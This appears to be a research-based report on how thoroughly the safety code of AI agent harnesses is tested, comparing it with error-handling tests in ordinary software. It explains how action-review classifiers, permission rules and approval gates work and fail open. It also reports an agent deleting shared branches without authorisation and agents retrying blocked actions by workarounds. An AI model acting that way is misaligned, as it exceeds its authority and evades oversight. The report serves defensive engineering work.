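# How much testing the safety code of AI agents receives

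## What is a safety code path, and what counts as testing it?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The model itself only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it inputs, finds requests for action in its output, carries them out and returns the results, often many times in a single task. Most of the harness does the agent's work, but some of it is safety code, which checks actions before they run, blocks them, asks a person to approve them, or removes passwords from text. This code can have bugs like any other software, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how well developers test it.

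Harnesses differ greatly in size. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, and found the same seven subsystems in each, including safety and permissions. The smallest, a research agent named Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and little protection beyond caps on steps, cost and time. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses written rules, a second model that reviews risky actions, and a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach.

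The word "harness" can mislead because it has several meanings. An agent harness wraps a model so that it can act. People who grade agents run them in an "evaluation harness", which scores them. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that programmers had "test harnesses" before generative AI existed.

### The kinds of safety code

A safety code path is the code that runs when an agent's harness checks, blocks, refuses or redacts something, or sends it to a person for approval. It also includes the code that runs when a check itself breaks. The main path is the route a program takes when nothing is wrong. A guardrail is any check outside the model that can allow, change or block an input, an output or an action.

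Screening is the most familiar kind. A screening path checks a text or an action with a classifier (a model or program that sorts things into acceptable and unacceptable) or a fixed rule, and acts on the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent whose incoming messages are checked by a small model for requests for help with maths homework. If the model finds one, the harness raises an error and the main agent never starts. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a developer who wants a check on every tool call has to attach it to the tools.

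Permission rules are cruder and more predictable. A Codex rule specifies the first words of a command, such as "git status", and whether to allow the command, forbid it or ask the user first. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk, and blocks those commands even when the user has turned off approvals. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes reads the approval setting only once, at start-up, so that malicious text cannot turn approvals off later.

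An approval gate is a point where the harness waits for a person to permit an action. It requires more code than displaying a yes-or-no prompt. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a saved state. The application then collects a decision, perhaps much later, and resumes the same run from that state.

Redaction removes secrets. Google's Gemini CLI, for instance, removes credentials from a command's environment before the command starts, partly by looking for variable names that contain words like TOKEN or SECRET.

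The refusal path is the code that runs after the model or a filter declines a request. When the reviewer in Codex denies an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it not to reach the same result by a workaround, according to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*. Stop controls halt an agent that keeps trying anyway. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

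### The model, the classifier and the code between them

People who discuss agent safety often conflate the model's trained tendency to refuse, the accuracy of a classifier, and the ordinary code that calls the classifier and obeys its verdict. An incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log shows how they differ. A user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The model's training might have stopped it from trying. When a model does go ahead, a classifier may recognise that the user never authorised the deletion. If the classifier answers "block", some code has to receive that answer, read it correctly and not run the command.

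Each of these can fail while the others work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Those figures measure the classifier's judgement. A team could score a classifier on stored conversations and get excellent results even if the shipped harness compared the verdict with a misspelt word and ran every command. The code can also be absent while the training remains. In Codex's Full Access mode the local environment enforces no rules, although *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has trained the model itself to obey policy.

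In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) study what they call LLM-dependent harness code (LLM is short for large language model). A statement in the harness is LLM-dependent if it relies, directly or through a chain of other statements, on at least one statement that calls a model. It can depend on the model through data (it uses something the model wrote) or through control (the model's output decides whether it runs). Much safety code is LLM-dependent, but the two categories only partly overlap. Code that formats the model's answer for the screen depends on the model but isn't safety code. The general-purpose agent OpenClaw limits how many requests one network address may send in a given period, and this protection works the same whatever the model writes.

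### Testing and evaluation

Testing checks whether a piece of code does what it should, and still does after each change, while evaluation measures how often the whole system behaves well. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) make roughly this distinction in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* and note that people often use the two words interchangeably. Anthropic's engineers, for example, define an evaluation as "a test for an AI system".

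A typical test has three steps, which programmers call arrange, act and assert. For example, the agent Mistral Vibe must ask before writing to a .env file, where developers often keep passwords. To test this rule, a developer would construct a request to overwrite the file, pass the request to the permission code, and assert that the result is "ask". The test needs no live model, so it is fast and should give the same result every time. It can run automatically whenever anyone edits the code, and a failure can delay the release.

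An evaluation gives the agent a task and grades what it does. Model outputs vary, so evaluators repeat the task and report a rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which has only a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. The grade covers the harness and the model together, so a bad grade doesn't show which of them was at fault. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice for this in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, and they want developers to test the inner parts of an agent as well. They use an old engineering distinction, in which evaluation checks whether a team is building the right product and testing checks whether the team is building it correctly.

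Safety code needs both tests with scripted verdicts and evaluations on real tasks. A test that scripts the classifier's verdict can't show that the classifier would recognise a dangerous deletion in real use. A system can score well on a hundred tasks even though its harness mishandles a lost connection to the classifier, if the connection never dropped during those tasks.

The clause about "each change" matters because these paths change. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, a Claude Code run with no person attached ended its process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In the documentation current in November 2026, Anthropic says that in such runs the blocked action doesn't go through and the agent keeps working. Either behaviour may be sensible, but a developer needs a test to be sure which one the software has after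 months of edits to the surrounding code.

### Mocks, coverage and mutation scores

Real classifiers are slow, cost money and vary in their answers, so tests usually replace them with mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component that returns a preset answer, such as a fake classifier that returns "block" for every input.

Line coverage and branch coverage are two common measures of how thorough a set of tests is. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests, so tests that run eight lines of a ten-line file give it 80% line coverage. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions that occur at least once during the tests. For example, suppose a program has a two-line rule: if a payment exceeds 100 euros, ask a person. One test with a payment of 500 euros runs both lines, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage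 is only 50% because no test has tried a payment of 100 euros or less.

Coverage records only that code ran, and a test can run a line without checking the result. The mutation score measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool inserts small faults into the program, one at a time, and the score is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail. In the payment rule, the tool might change "exceeds 100" to "is at least 100". If no test uses a payment of exactly 100, every test still passes and the fault goes undetected. If the tests catch six faults out of ten, the score is 60%.

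Fault injection sounds similar, but the tester leaves the program unchanged and causes an error around it, such as a timeout, to see how the system responds.

### A guarded tool call with six exits

The following pseudocode is a made-up example of a safety code path. The function receives an action that the model has proposed and passes it to a classifier, which returns "allow", "block" or "ask". "Ask" means that a person should decide.

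```
function guarded_call(action):
    try:
        reply = classifier.review(action, time_limit = 10 seconds)
    on timeout or error:
        return stop("no verdict")             # exit 5: classifier failed
    verdict = parse(reply)
    if verdict is "allow":
        return run(action)                    # exit 1: allowed
    if verdict is "block":
        return refuse("blocked")              # exit 2: blocked
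    if verdict is "ask":
        answer = ask_person(action, time_limit = 5 minutes)
        if answer is "yes":
            return run(action)                # exit 3: person approved
        return refuse("not approved")         # exit 4: person denied or silent
    return stop("unreadable verdict")         # exit 6: verdict made no sense
```

The action runs at two of the exits, "allowed" and "person approved", and must not run at the other four. A mistake in any of those lines could let through something the harness was supposed to hold back, or could halt harmless work. The example fails closed, meaning it stops the action when the check doesn't work. Software that fails open lets the action through. A guardrails library from OpenAI fails open by default, so when a check breaks, the program continues as if the check had found nothing.

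All six exits have counterparts in real products. In auto mode, Anthropic's harness blocks an action if the classifier's response doesn't parse. It also blocks the action if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, a case that a programmer could easily overlook. Such refusals presumably happen because a description of a dangerous action can itself look dangerous. According to the same documentation, a run without a person present denies calls that need approval, unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. Codex treats a timeout differently from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

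In ordinary use, though, nearly all actions stay within the sandbox and need no review. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The snapshot has no category for reviews that timed out or came back unreadable.

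Approval by a person is almost as lopsided. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. But it also reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial by the classifier. A session contains many actions, so blocks that are rare per action can still happen weekly on a busy team, and someone would probably notice if the "blocked" exit stopped working altogether. The exits for a failed classifier or a garbled verdict are not used often enough for their bugs to be noticed this way.

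This matters because developers do much of their checking by using the agent. Anthropic's engineers write that teams building agents get surprisingly far at first on manual testing, intuition and using their own product. A developer who works that way for a week will trigger the "allowed" exit hundreds of times and may never trigger the last two.

Dangerous cases are also hard to provoke with a live model. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overstepping because, for each one, an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label the attempt. OpenAI supplemented its internal traffic with synthetic cases for much the same reason. Safety paths also run rarely and, when they work, add no feature that users can see. One hypothesis, then, is that developers write fewer tests for them than for the main path.

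It is plausible that safety code has fewer tests because it rarely runs, but this could well be wrong. Developers largely avoid the difficulty of provoking a dangerous action when they can use a mock that returns "block" on demand, and a rule with a clear input and answer is among the easiest parts of a harness to test. Codex even lets developers include examples in a permission rule of commands it should and shouldn't match, and the harness checks them each time it loads the rule. Developers may also take more care over safety code because they know what it is for. We therefore need to look at the tests themselves to find out how many a low-traffic path has.

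## How well is error-handling code tested in ordinary software?

Ordinary programs also have to handle rare problems, such as a full disk, a server that stops responding, or a user who enters 13 for the month. In many programming languages, the program then raises an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution and jumps to code written for that problem, called an error handler. In the guarded tool call above, the exits for a classifier timeout and a nonsensical verdict are also error handlers. Researchers have studied error handlers in ordinary software for decades, and have measured both the damage that bad ones do and how thoroughly developers test them.

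### Catastrophic failures and their causes

The best-known evidence comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They examined 198 user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five systems that store or process data across many machines. They drew the sample at random from serious bug reports dated 2010 or later. For each failure they read the discussion, logs, code and fix, and they reproduced 73 of the failures.

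The study counted a failure as catastrophic if it prevented all or most users from using the system normally, for example by taking down the whole cluster of machines or losing most of the users' data. Of the 198 failures, 48 met this definition. In 44 of those 48, or 92%, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Mishandled errors caused only 25% of the other failures, and about 41% of the whole sample. Summaries that call all 198 failures catastrophic are wrong and overstate the result.

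Crude mistakes in the error handler led to 35% of the catastrophic failures. In 25% of all the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only wrote a log message. In another 8%, it shut down the entire cluster because the developer had told it to catch a very broad class of errors, including harmless ones. In the last 2%, a single failure, the handler contained an unfinished "TODO" note, and the resulting bug disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines.

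A further 23% of the catastrophic failures came from mistakes that only someone familiar with the system would recognise, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed these mistakes. Yuan and colleagues conclude that nobody had properly tested those lines. The remaining 34% were harder to expose. In one case, a machine with faulty memory reported nearly every block of data it read as corrupt. HDFS marked the blocks as permanently lost without checking them, so users could no longer read them.

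To find out whether the crude patterns existed elsewhere, the researchers wrote a checker named Aspirator, which analyses a program without running it. They applied it to nine systems containing 36,745 error handlers. They judged 121 of its warnings to be bugs, 379 to be bad practice and 115 to be false alarms. They reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed 70 more and rejected 17. Most of these teams already ran other checkers on their code. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own source code that the researchers had added only to make it compile.

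Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how often error handlers work, because it started from failures. In all but one of the catastrophic failures that involved bad error handling, developers had anticipated the error and written a handler for it, but the handler was wrong. An older study attributed a smaller share of failures to error handling. According to Yuan and colleagues, Sullivan's analysis of IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989 traced 21% of failures, and 36% of those with high impact, to incorrect error recovery.

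### How much error-handling code the tests run

*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) examined the tests of 27 Java libraries. The researchers wanted teams with good testing habits, so they chose libraries with at least 11 years of development, 21 of them from the Apache Commons project. They built a tool that measures test coverage of error-handling code separately from the rest, which ordinary coverage tools don't do.

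Java code that deals with exceptions has four parts. A "try" block holds the code that might fail, and a "catch" block handles the exception if that code fails. A "finally" block runs in either case, usually to clean up. A "throw" statement raises an exception. In the median library, the tests ran 82% of all instructions. The medians below for the four parts follow from Lima and colleagues' figures for each library.

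| Part of the code | Median share of instructions that tests ran | Size of the difference from the remaining code (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|
| try blocks | 83% | 0.06 (negligible) |
| finally blocks | 87% | 0.16 (small) |
| catch blocks | 45% | 0.74 (large) |
| throw statements | 43% | 0.82 (large) |

Cliff's delta measures how separate two groups of numbers are, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. A delta of 0.74 means that coverage of code outside catch blocks in one randomly chosen library will be higher than coverage of catch blocks in another about 87% of the time.

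Try and finally blocks run even when nothing goes wrong, and tests cover them about as well as other code. Coverage is lower only in code that cannot run until something fails, and the size of the difference varies widely between libraries. Tests ran every instruction in the catch blocks of CLI, a small library that interprets command-line options. In DBCP, which manages database connections, tests ran 3% of the instructions in catch blocks, although they covered 70% of the library overall.

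One of the study's results seems to contradict the others. Lima and colleagues report that branches in exception-handling code are better covered than other branches, with a large effect of 0.80, but the numbers behind this comparison can't be right. A program's overall branch coverage has to lie between the coverage of its exception-handling branches and that of its other branches. For BCEL, a library that analyses compiled Java programs, the paper gives 38% for all branches, 33% for those in exception-handling code and 4% for the others. Another library, Functor, has no try, catch or finally blocks, so its "other" branches are all of its branches. The two figures should be identical, but they are 38% and 66%.

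The paper describes overall branch coverage as the sum of the two parts, but percentages of different totals can't be added. The apparent reversal is therefore not evidence about the tests. A narrower comparison in the same study avoids this problem and agrees with the table. In that comparison, tests covered branches inside catch blocks less well than branches outside them, with an effect size of 0.59.

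The researchers also measured mutation scores by inserting 12,331 faults of seven kinds. More than half of the faults deleted a throw statement. Others deleted a catch block or made it pass the exception on instead of handling it. The tests detected 68% of the faults, which Lima and colleagues found surprisingly good. They treat 68% as a minimum because some of the faults may not have changed the program's behaviour, which would make them impossible to detect.

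The true figure may well be lower than 68%. A test can't detect that a throw statement is missing if it never reaches the place where the statement was. In Apache's Exec library, tests ran only 31% of the instructions in throw statements, yet the study counts all 29 deletions as detected. In BCEL, tests ran 1%, and the study counts 296 of 406 deletions as detected. The most likely explanation is that many of the altered programs no longer compiled and the tool treated a failed build as a failed test. For example, deleting a throw statement can easily let a method reach its end without returning a required value, and Java won't compile such a method. If so, the compiler caught many of these faults, and the tests caught fewer than the 68% figure suggests.

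The results for finally blocks depend less on this puzzle. They also show the limits of coverage, since a test can run clean-up code without checking that anything got cleaned up. Tests run most finally blocks, but when the researchers deleted a whole block, the median library's tests detected the deletion only 59% of the time.

### How many tests provoke an error

Another approach is to count the tests that deliberately cause an exception. In *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior*, Marcilio and Furia did this for 1,157 popular Java projects and found that 13% of the 1.12 million tests were of this kind and that a third of the projects had no such tests. An earlier study of 417 Java projects by Dalton and colleagues (2020) had a similar result. In that study, 61% of projects with tests had at least one test of an exception, compared with 66% in Marcilio and Furia's study. Both percentages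 leave out projects without tests. Marcilio and Furia discarded 1,128 of the 2,672 projects they started with because they detected no tests in the usual Java framework.

The study didn't measure how much of the programs' behaviour is exceptional, so we can't tell whether 13% is low. The kinds of exception that developers test are more informative. Java distinguishes "unchecked" exceptions, which often signal a programming mistake such as an invalid argument, from "checked" ones, which signal conditions that a robust program should recover from, such as a file that can't be read. Tests target unchecked exceptions about twice as often as checked ones. This may be partly because programs contain more of them, but it is also much easier to pass a function an invalid argument than to make a disk fail during a test.

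In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) monitored the tests of 25 widely used Python systems and recorded every exception, including those the program caught itself and the tests never saw. Of the 5,372 methods (named pieces of code) that ran, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. The median method in this group raised an exception in one call out of ten. For example, tests called a method in Python's calendar library 221 times, and only three of those calls used an invalid month.

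Three may be enough, since a developer can test the rule adequately by trying month 0 and month 13. The share of calls that raise exceptions doesn't by itself show how well the code is tested. Hora and Fraser found a method in the web framework Flask that raised an exception in 98% of calls, because it used the exception as an ordinary way to signal "no". It would be most useful to know how many error paths never ran, but this can't be determined from the study, which counts a method as free of exceptions whether it has no error path or the tests never triggered one.

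A 2015 survey of 154 developers by Ebert and colleagues produced the most pessimistic figure in this literature. According to Lima and colleagues, it showed that about 70% of software companies did not test exception handling and had no specific technique for doing so. That figure is based on what developers said about their employers more than ten years ago, and it is hard to reconcile with the two thirds of Java projects that contain such tests. The coverage results are better evidence because they come from running the tests.

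### Why these paths escape the tests

Rare triggers are part of the explanation. In the sample that Yuan and colleagues studied, 77% of failures required at least two events, such as a machine losing its connection and then reconnecting, and in 88% of those cases the order mattered. Developers who start from normal operation and inject errors at random have a very large number of sequences to try.

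Many errors also come from outside the program. Wilson's (2022) review of the study by Lima and colleagues, also titled *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, mentions that timeouts, dropped network connections and permission errors are difficult to simulate. The coverage figures fit this. The two libraries with the lowest coverage of catch blocks, at 3% each, were DBCP, which connects to databases, and Net, which connects to other computers over network protocols. Net had low test coverage overall, but DBCP did not.

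A developer can instead use a real database or connection in the test, but the test may then become flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. Lima and colleagues give this flakiness as one reason exception handling is harder to test than other code. Each false failure wastes time, so a busy team has a motive to delete the test.

Other reasons have more to do with people. Yuan and colleagues report that some developers thought the errors too minor to handle, and others believed they would never happen. One handler in HBase contained only a comment saying the error would never happen, but a very large number could overflow and cause it, possibly losing data. Sometimes developers didn't understand where an exception came from. One comment in CloudStack, a system for managing cloud servers, read, "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Developers also tend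 to put new features ahead of error handling when a release date approaches.

*On the investigation of exception pull request characteristics* examined 988 proposed changes to exception-related code in Apache's Java projects and found no significant difference in developers' engagement between these changes and others. Most of the changes were improvements rather than repairs. Lack of motivation may be less of an obstacle to testing this code than the difficulty of thinking of the right situation to test.

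The failures in the 2014 study support this reading, because most were easy to reproduce once somebody understood them. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures, and that 98% needed no more than three machines. They recommend working backwards from the error handler to a test that triggers it, instead of starting the whole system and waiting for an injected error to reach the handler.

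### Two outages in 2025

Large companies with experienced reliability teams still run into this problem. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud and Google Workspace services failed around the world. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Every request to Google Cloud passes through a system called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, Google had added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. In Google's words, the code path that later failed "was never exercised during this rollout".

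Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code had no handler for blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code path everywhere within forty. In a shorter report on its status page, Google (2025) promised better error handling and "comprehensive testing for handling of invalid data".

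A second gap appeared during recovery, when so many copies of Service Control restarted at once in the largest regions that they overloaded the database they all depended on. One region needed up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control lacked appropriate randomized exponential backoff, the usual protection against this problem, in which each copy waits longer after every failed attempt, with some randomness so that they don't all try again together. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) suggests, as a guess, that such behaviour is hard to test because a system is seldom in the state that requires it.

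Missing backoff may be common. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) found 113 retry policies in source code after removing duplicates and documentation. Its first search suggested eight cases with random delays, but reading the code confirmed only three distinct ones, two of which were examples in documentation. The count is rough because the search also missed retry logic in ten of the cases checked for omissions, a third of that sample. The finding concerns whether the protection exists, not whether anyone tests it.

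The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025 involved protective code more directly. Cloudflare runs a firewall that inspects web requests and blocks malicious ones. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers were enlarging the part of each request that the firewall inspects, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so the engineers turned the tool off with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a firewall rule that malfunctions.

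The killswitch had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a further set of rules. It skipped the rule correctly, but a later line tried to store the skipped rule's results, and the program raised an error. For about 25 minutes, some customers' websites returned only error pages. Those customers account for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. The mistake had been in the code for many years.

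Good test coverage might not have prevented this outage. Rules with the "execute" action ran all the time, and the killswitch had disabled rules of other kinds. Tests could therefore have run every line and taken every branch without ever using the killswitch on an "execute" rule. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still strongly supports killswitches, because unexpected behaviour is inevitable and operators need ways to change a running system.

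Both companies confirm that a policy or protection path had not run under the relevant conditions before it failed. Neither describes its automated tests for that path. Google, for instance, may well have tested the new quota checks with valid policies but not with blank fields. We also can't tell from two prominent outages how often untested protection code causes problems, because nobody wrote a post-mortem the many times such code worked.

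### What carries over to guardrails

A guardrail is partly a designed feature and partly an error handler, and these findings apply more clearly to the error handling. A developer can test a rule that blocks a forbidden command with a single input, just as Python's developers test that the calendar rejects month 13. By this comparison, the ordinary "blocked" exit should have better tests than a typical catch block.

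The figures for throw statements are a reason for doubt. A throw statement is often a deliberate refusal too, since it stops an operation when the code detects something unacceptable. Yet the median library's tests ran only 43% of the instructions in such statements. Libraries contain hundreds of them, though, and many guard against minor misuse, whereas the main purpose of an agent's permission module is to block actions. It isn't obvious which of the two comparisons is better.

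Code that handles a classifier timing out or returning nonsense is much closer to ordinary error handling. It is often a catch block, and like much of DBCP it depends on an outside service. The older studies therefore suggest that safety code is tested unevenly, with decent tests for clear verdicts and few for cases where the check itself breaks. An average over all of an agent's safety code could hide this difference in the studies of agent projects.

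The programming language may also matter. Yuan and colleagues think developers anticipated nearly every error partly because the Java compiler forces them to write a handler for each checked exception. Python has no such requirement, so a developer writing a harness in it can forget to handle a classifier failure.

Guardrail failures can also be harder to notice than outages. The 2014 study relied on failures that users had reported, but when a guardrail fails open, meaning it allows an action it should have blocked, the user may see nothing unusual. A similar study of bug reports about agents would miss many of these failures, though it would find cases where guardrails wrongly stopped work.

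After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both announced that they would make more of their checks fail open. That is sensible for a quota check, where a mistake lets a customer briefly exceed a limit. But if the check that fails is one that decides whether an agent may delete a company's files, letting the action through could do far more harm than making the user wait.

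## Do open-source agent projects test their safety code less than the rest?

Ordinary software is only an indirect guide to agents, but three groups of researchers have examined the tests of open-source agents. One group ran the tests of ten agents and recorded which code the tests executed. Another read through 157 projects, looking for safeguards and tests of them. The third classified individual tests from 478 projects. None of the groups aimed to compare safety code with other code, so we have to make the comparison using categories that only partly match safety code.

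### Test coverage in ten agents

Xiong and colleagues selected ten agents with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting website where users can star projects they like. Each agent also needed a recent release and tests that the researchers could run. Six help with programming. The others are two research agents, an agent that operates a web browser, and the general-purpose OpenClaw. The smallest has about 13,000 lines of code and the largest 851,000.

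The researchers were most interested in LLM-dependent harness code, which uses or acts on a model's output. They cite *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, which found that many agent bugs arise where model and harness meet. To find this code, they wrote a tool that starts from every call to a model, marks the statements that use the reply, then marks the statements that depend on those, and so on until none are left. On average, the marked code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches. The share of branches is probably higher because the harness has to check the format of each reply, identify which tool the model requested, and choose what to do next.

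The researchers then ran each project's own tests. On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines in LLM-dependent code, compared with 49.48% of the lines in the whole project. Branch coverage was higher in LLM-dependent code, at 41.18%, than in the whole project, at 36.84%. The table gives the results for each agent, rounded to whole percentages.

| Agent | Lines: LLM-dependent / whole project | Branches: LLM-dependent / whole project | Mutation score of LLM-dependent code |
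|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93 / 72 | 83 / 61 | 71 |
| Roo Code | 68 / 57 | 62 / 49 | 61 |
| OpenClaw | 57 / 60 | 51 / 51 | 53 |
| OpenHands | 55 / 67 | 53 / 50 | 42 |
| Aider | 54 / 59 | 49 / 49 | 35 |
| SWE-agent | 45 / 59 | 44 / 41 | 24 |
| Browser Use | 28 / 38 | 25 / 26 | 25 |
| PR-Agent | 27 / 38 | 26 / 28 | 17 |
| GPT Researcher | 11 / 26 | 11 / 10 | 4 |
| RD-Agent | 5 / 21 | 7 / 4 | 4 |

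The whole-project figures include the LLM-dependent code, so comparing the two understates how much that code differs from the rest. After subtracting it from the totals, we find that the tests ran about 51.5% of the remaining lines and 36% of the branches. LLM-dependent code therefore has about seven percentage points less line coverage than the rest, but about five points more branch coverage.

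Line coverage probably overstates how well tests exercise the code that doesn't depend on an LLM. When a test loads a Python file, the import statements and the opening line of each function count as having run, even if the test never calls the function. Those lines don't depend on a model, so they raise the figure only for the non-LLM code. This would explain why RD-Agent's tests ran 21% of its lines but took only 4% of its branches. It also fits the differences between languages. LLM-dependent code had lower line coverage than the whole project in all seven of the agents that the researchers class as Python, but in only one of the three written in TypeScript.

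Branch coverage is the better measure of how well safety code is tested, because that code consists largely of decisions. In six of the ten agents, branch coverage was higher for LLM-dependent code than for the project as a whole, and in the other four the difference was less than two percentage points. Xiong and colleagues reasonably conclude that this code receives limited attention given how much depends on it, but their figures don't show that developers test it less than the rest.

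Test coverage varies far more between projects than between the two kinds of code. Tests reached 5% of the LLM-dependent lines in RD-Agent and 93% in Kimi Code, whose developers have written reusable test helpers that imitate a model's replies. Most of these agents are also tested much less thoroughly than established software. In the mature Java libraries that Lima and colleagues studied, tests reached a median of 82% of all instructions.

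The mutation scores are lower still, averaging 33.60%. The researchers inserted faults only into the LLM-dependent code, which in OpenClaw alone produced 46,967 altered versions of the program. The tests never ran 38.36% of the faults, and ran another 25.92% without failing. They detected only slightly more than half of the faults they ran.

### Guards compared with other decisions

We can infer little about guardrails from these averages, because most LLM-dependent code has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues therefore drew a random sample of 700 decisions from the LLM-dependent code, where a decision is a condition in the program, like the one after "if". Two people labelled every decision by its job in the agent and by the kind of judgement it involves. Their agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

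The researchers then found that the tests covered every outcome for 25.57% of the decisions, only some outcomes for 24.57%, and none for 49.86%. The table below shows how often the tests covered every outcome for several kinds of decision. A decision can appear in two rows, once for its job and once for its kind of judgement. The 95% intervals show the range of true shares that would fit a sample of that size.

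| Kind of decision | Tests tried every outcome | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a policy whether something is allowed ("policy guard") | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33 to 67% |
| Handling the model's requests for tools | 63 of 165 | 38% | 31 to 46% |
| Comparing a value with a list or pattern | 71 of 233 | 30% | 25 to 37% |
| All sampled decisions | 179 of 700 | 26% | 22 to 29% |
| Checking that data is present and has the right form | 73 of 330 | 22% | 18 to 27% |
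| Handling what comes back from tools | 16 of 87 | 18% | 12 to 28% |
| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 | 18% | 10 to 30% |
| Choosing the agent's next step ("orchestration") | 14 of 98 | 14% | 9 to 23% |

Policy guards had the best coverage of any category in the study. Thirty decisions is a small sample, but the whole interval lies above the average for all decisions, so the guards' lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. The size of the lead is much less certain, because the top category out of fifteen is likely to have benefited from some luck. The decisions also come from only ten projects, and the paper gives no breakdown by project. If many of the 30 guards belong to a well-tested agent like Kimi Code, 50% would overstate what is typical.

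Error recovery's share of 17.65% is lower than the average, but with 51 decisions a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Its tests do seem clearly worse than those of the policy guards, but there is no clear difference from the ordinary code around it. Orchestration, which has no special connection with safety, scored lower than error recovery.

A single safety check can contain several of these kinds of decision. In the guarded tool call, the line that checks whether the verdict is "block" resembles a policy guard. The step that reads the classifier's reply must check the reply's form, and tests fully exercised only 22% of such decisions. If the reply makes no sense, the program enters something like error recovery. Developers may therefore have tested the guard's "blocked" branch but not the two branches that handle a broken check.

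The sample probably misses some safety code. The researchers' tool marks only code that depends on a model's output, so it would miss a limit on requests per minute, or a filter that checks a user's message before it reaches a model. It may also miss a handler for a classifier that never replies, because there is no output to depend on. The 51 recovery decisions mostly concern replies that did arrive, so we can't tell from this study whether the handlers for missing replies have better or worse tests.

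### Obeying a verdict and reaching the right one

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the guards did well because developers often put a policy in its own function, which a test can replace with a mock. Two short tests can then cover every outcome of an approval gate, for example. One makes the mock return "deny" and asserts that the tool didn't run, and the other makes it return "allow" and asserts that the tool did run.

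These tests are useful because a harness that runs denied commands is dangerous even if its policy is good. But they would still pass if the real policy allowed every command, so the 50% figure doesn't mean developers have tested half of their safety policies.

The code that determines the verdict is usually elsewhere and may have its own tests. A written rule typically compares a command with a list of patterns, and tests fully covered 30% of the decisions that make such comparisons. That category also includes much code unrelated to safety, so the figure is only a rough indication.

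Mocks are common in all ten agents. Xiong and colleagues note that *Tangent* (2026), a study of agent applications by Pan, Stennett and colleagues, also found heavy use of mocks. *Tangent* is mainly about the kinds of test developers write, such as whether a test covers one function or a whole system, so it offers little evidence of how thoroughly they test guards.

How easily a developer can create the necessary input also explains much of the rest of the table. A tool request follows a fixed format, with a named tool and a list of arguments, so a developer can write a valid request and vary it. Free text is much harder to vary systematically. Tests tried every outcome for 43% of decisions about tool requests represented as data, but for only 18% of decisions about model-generated text. The lower figure is worrying for filters that look for passwords or forbidden content in a model's answer,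 because they have to process free text.

### Safeguards and tests in 157 projects

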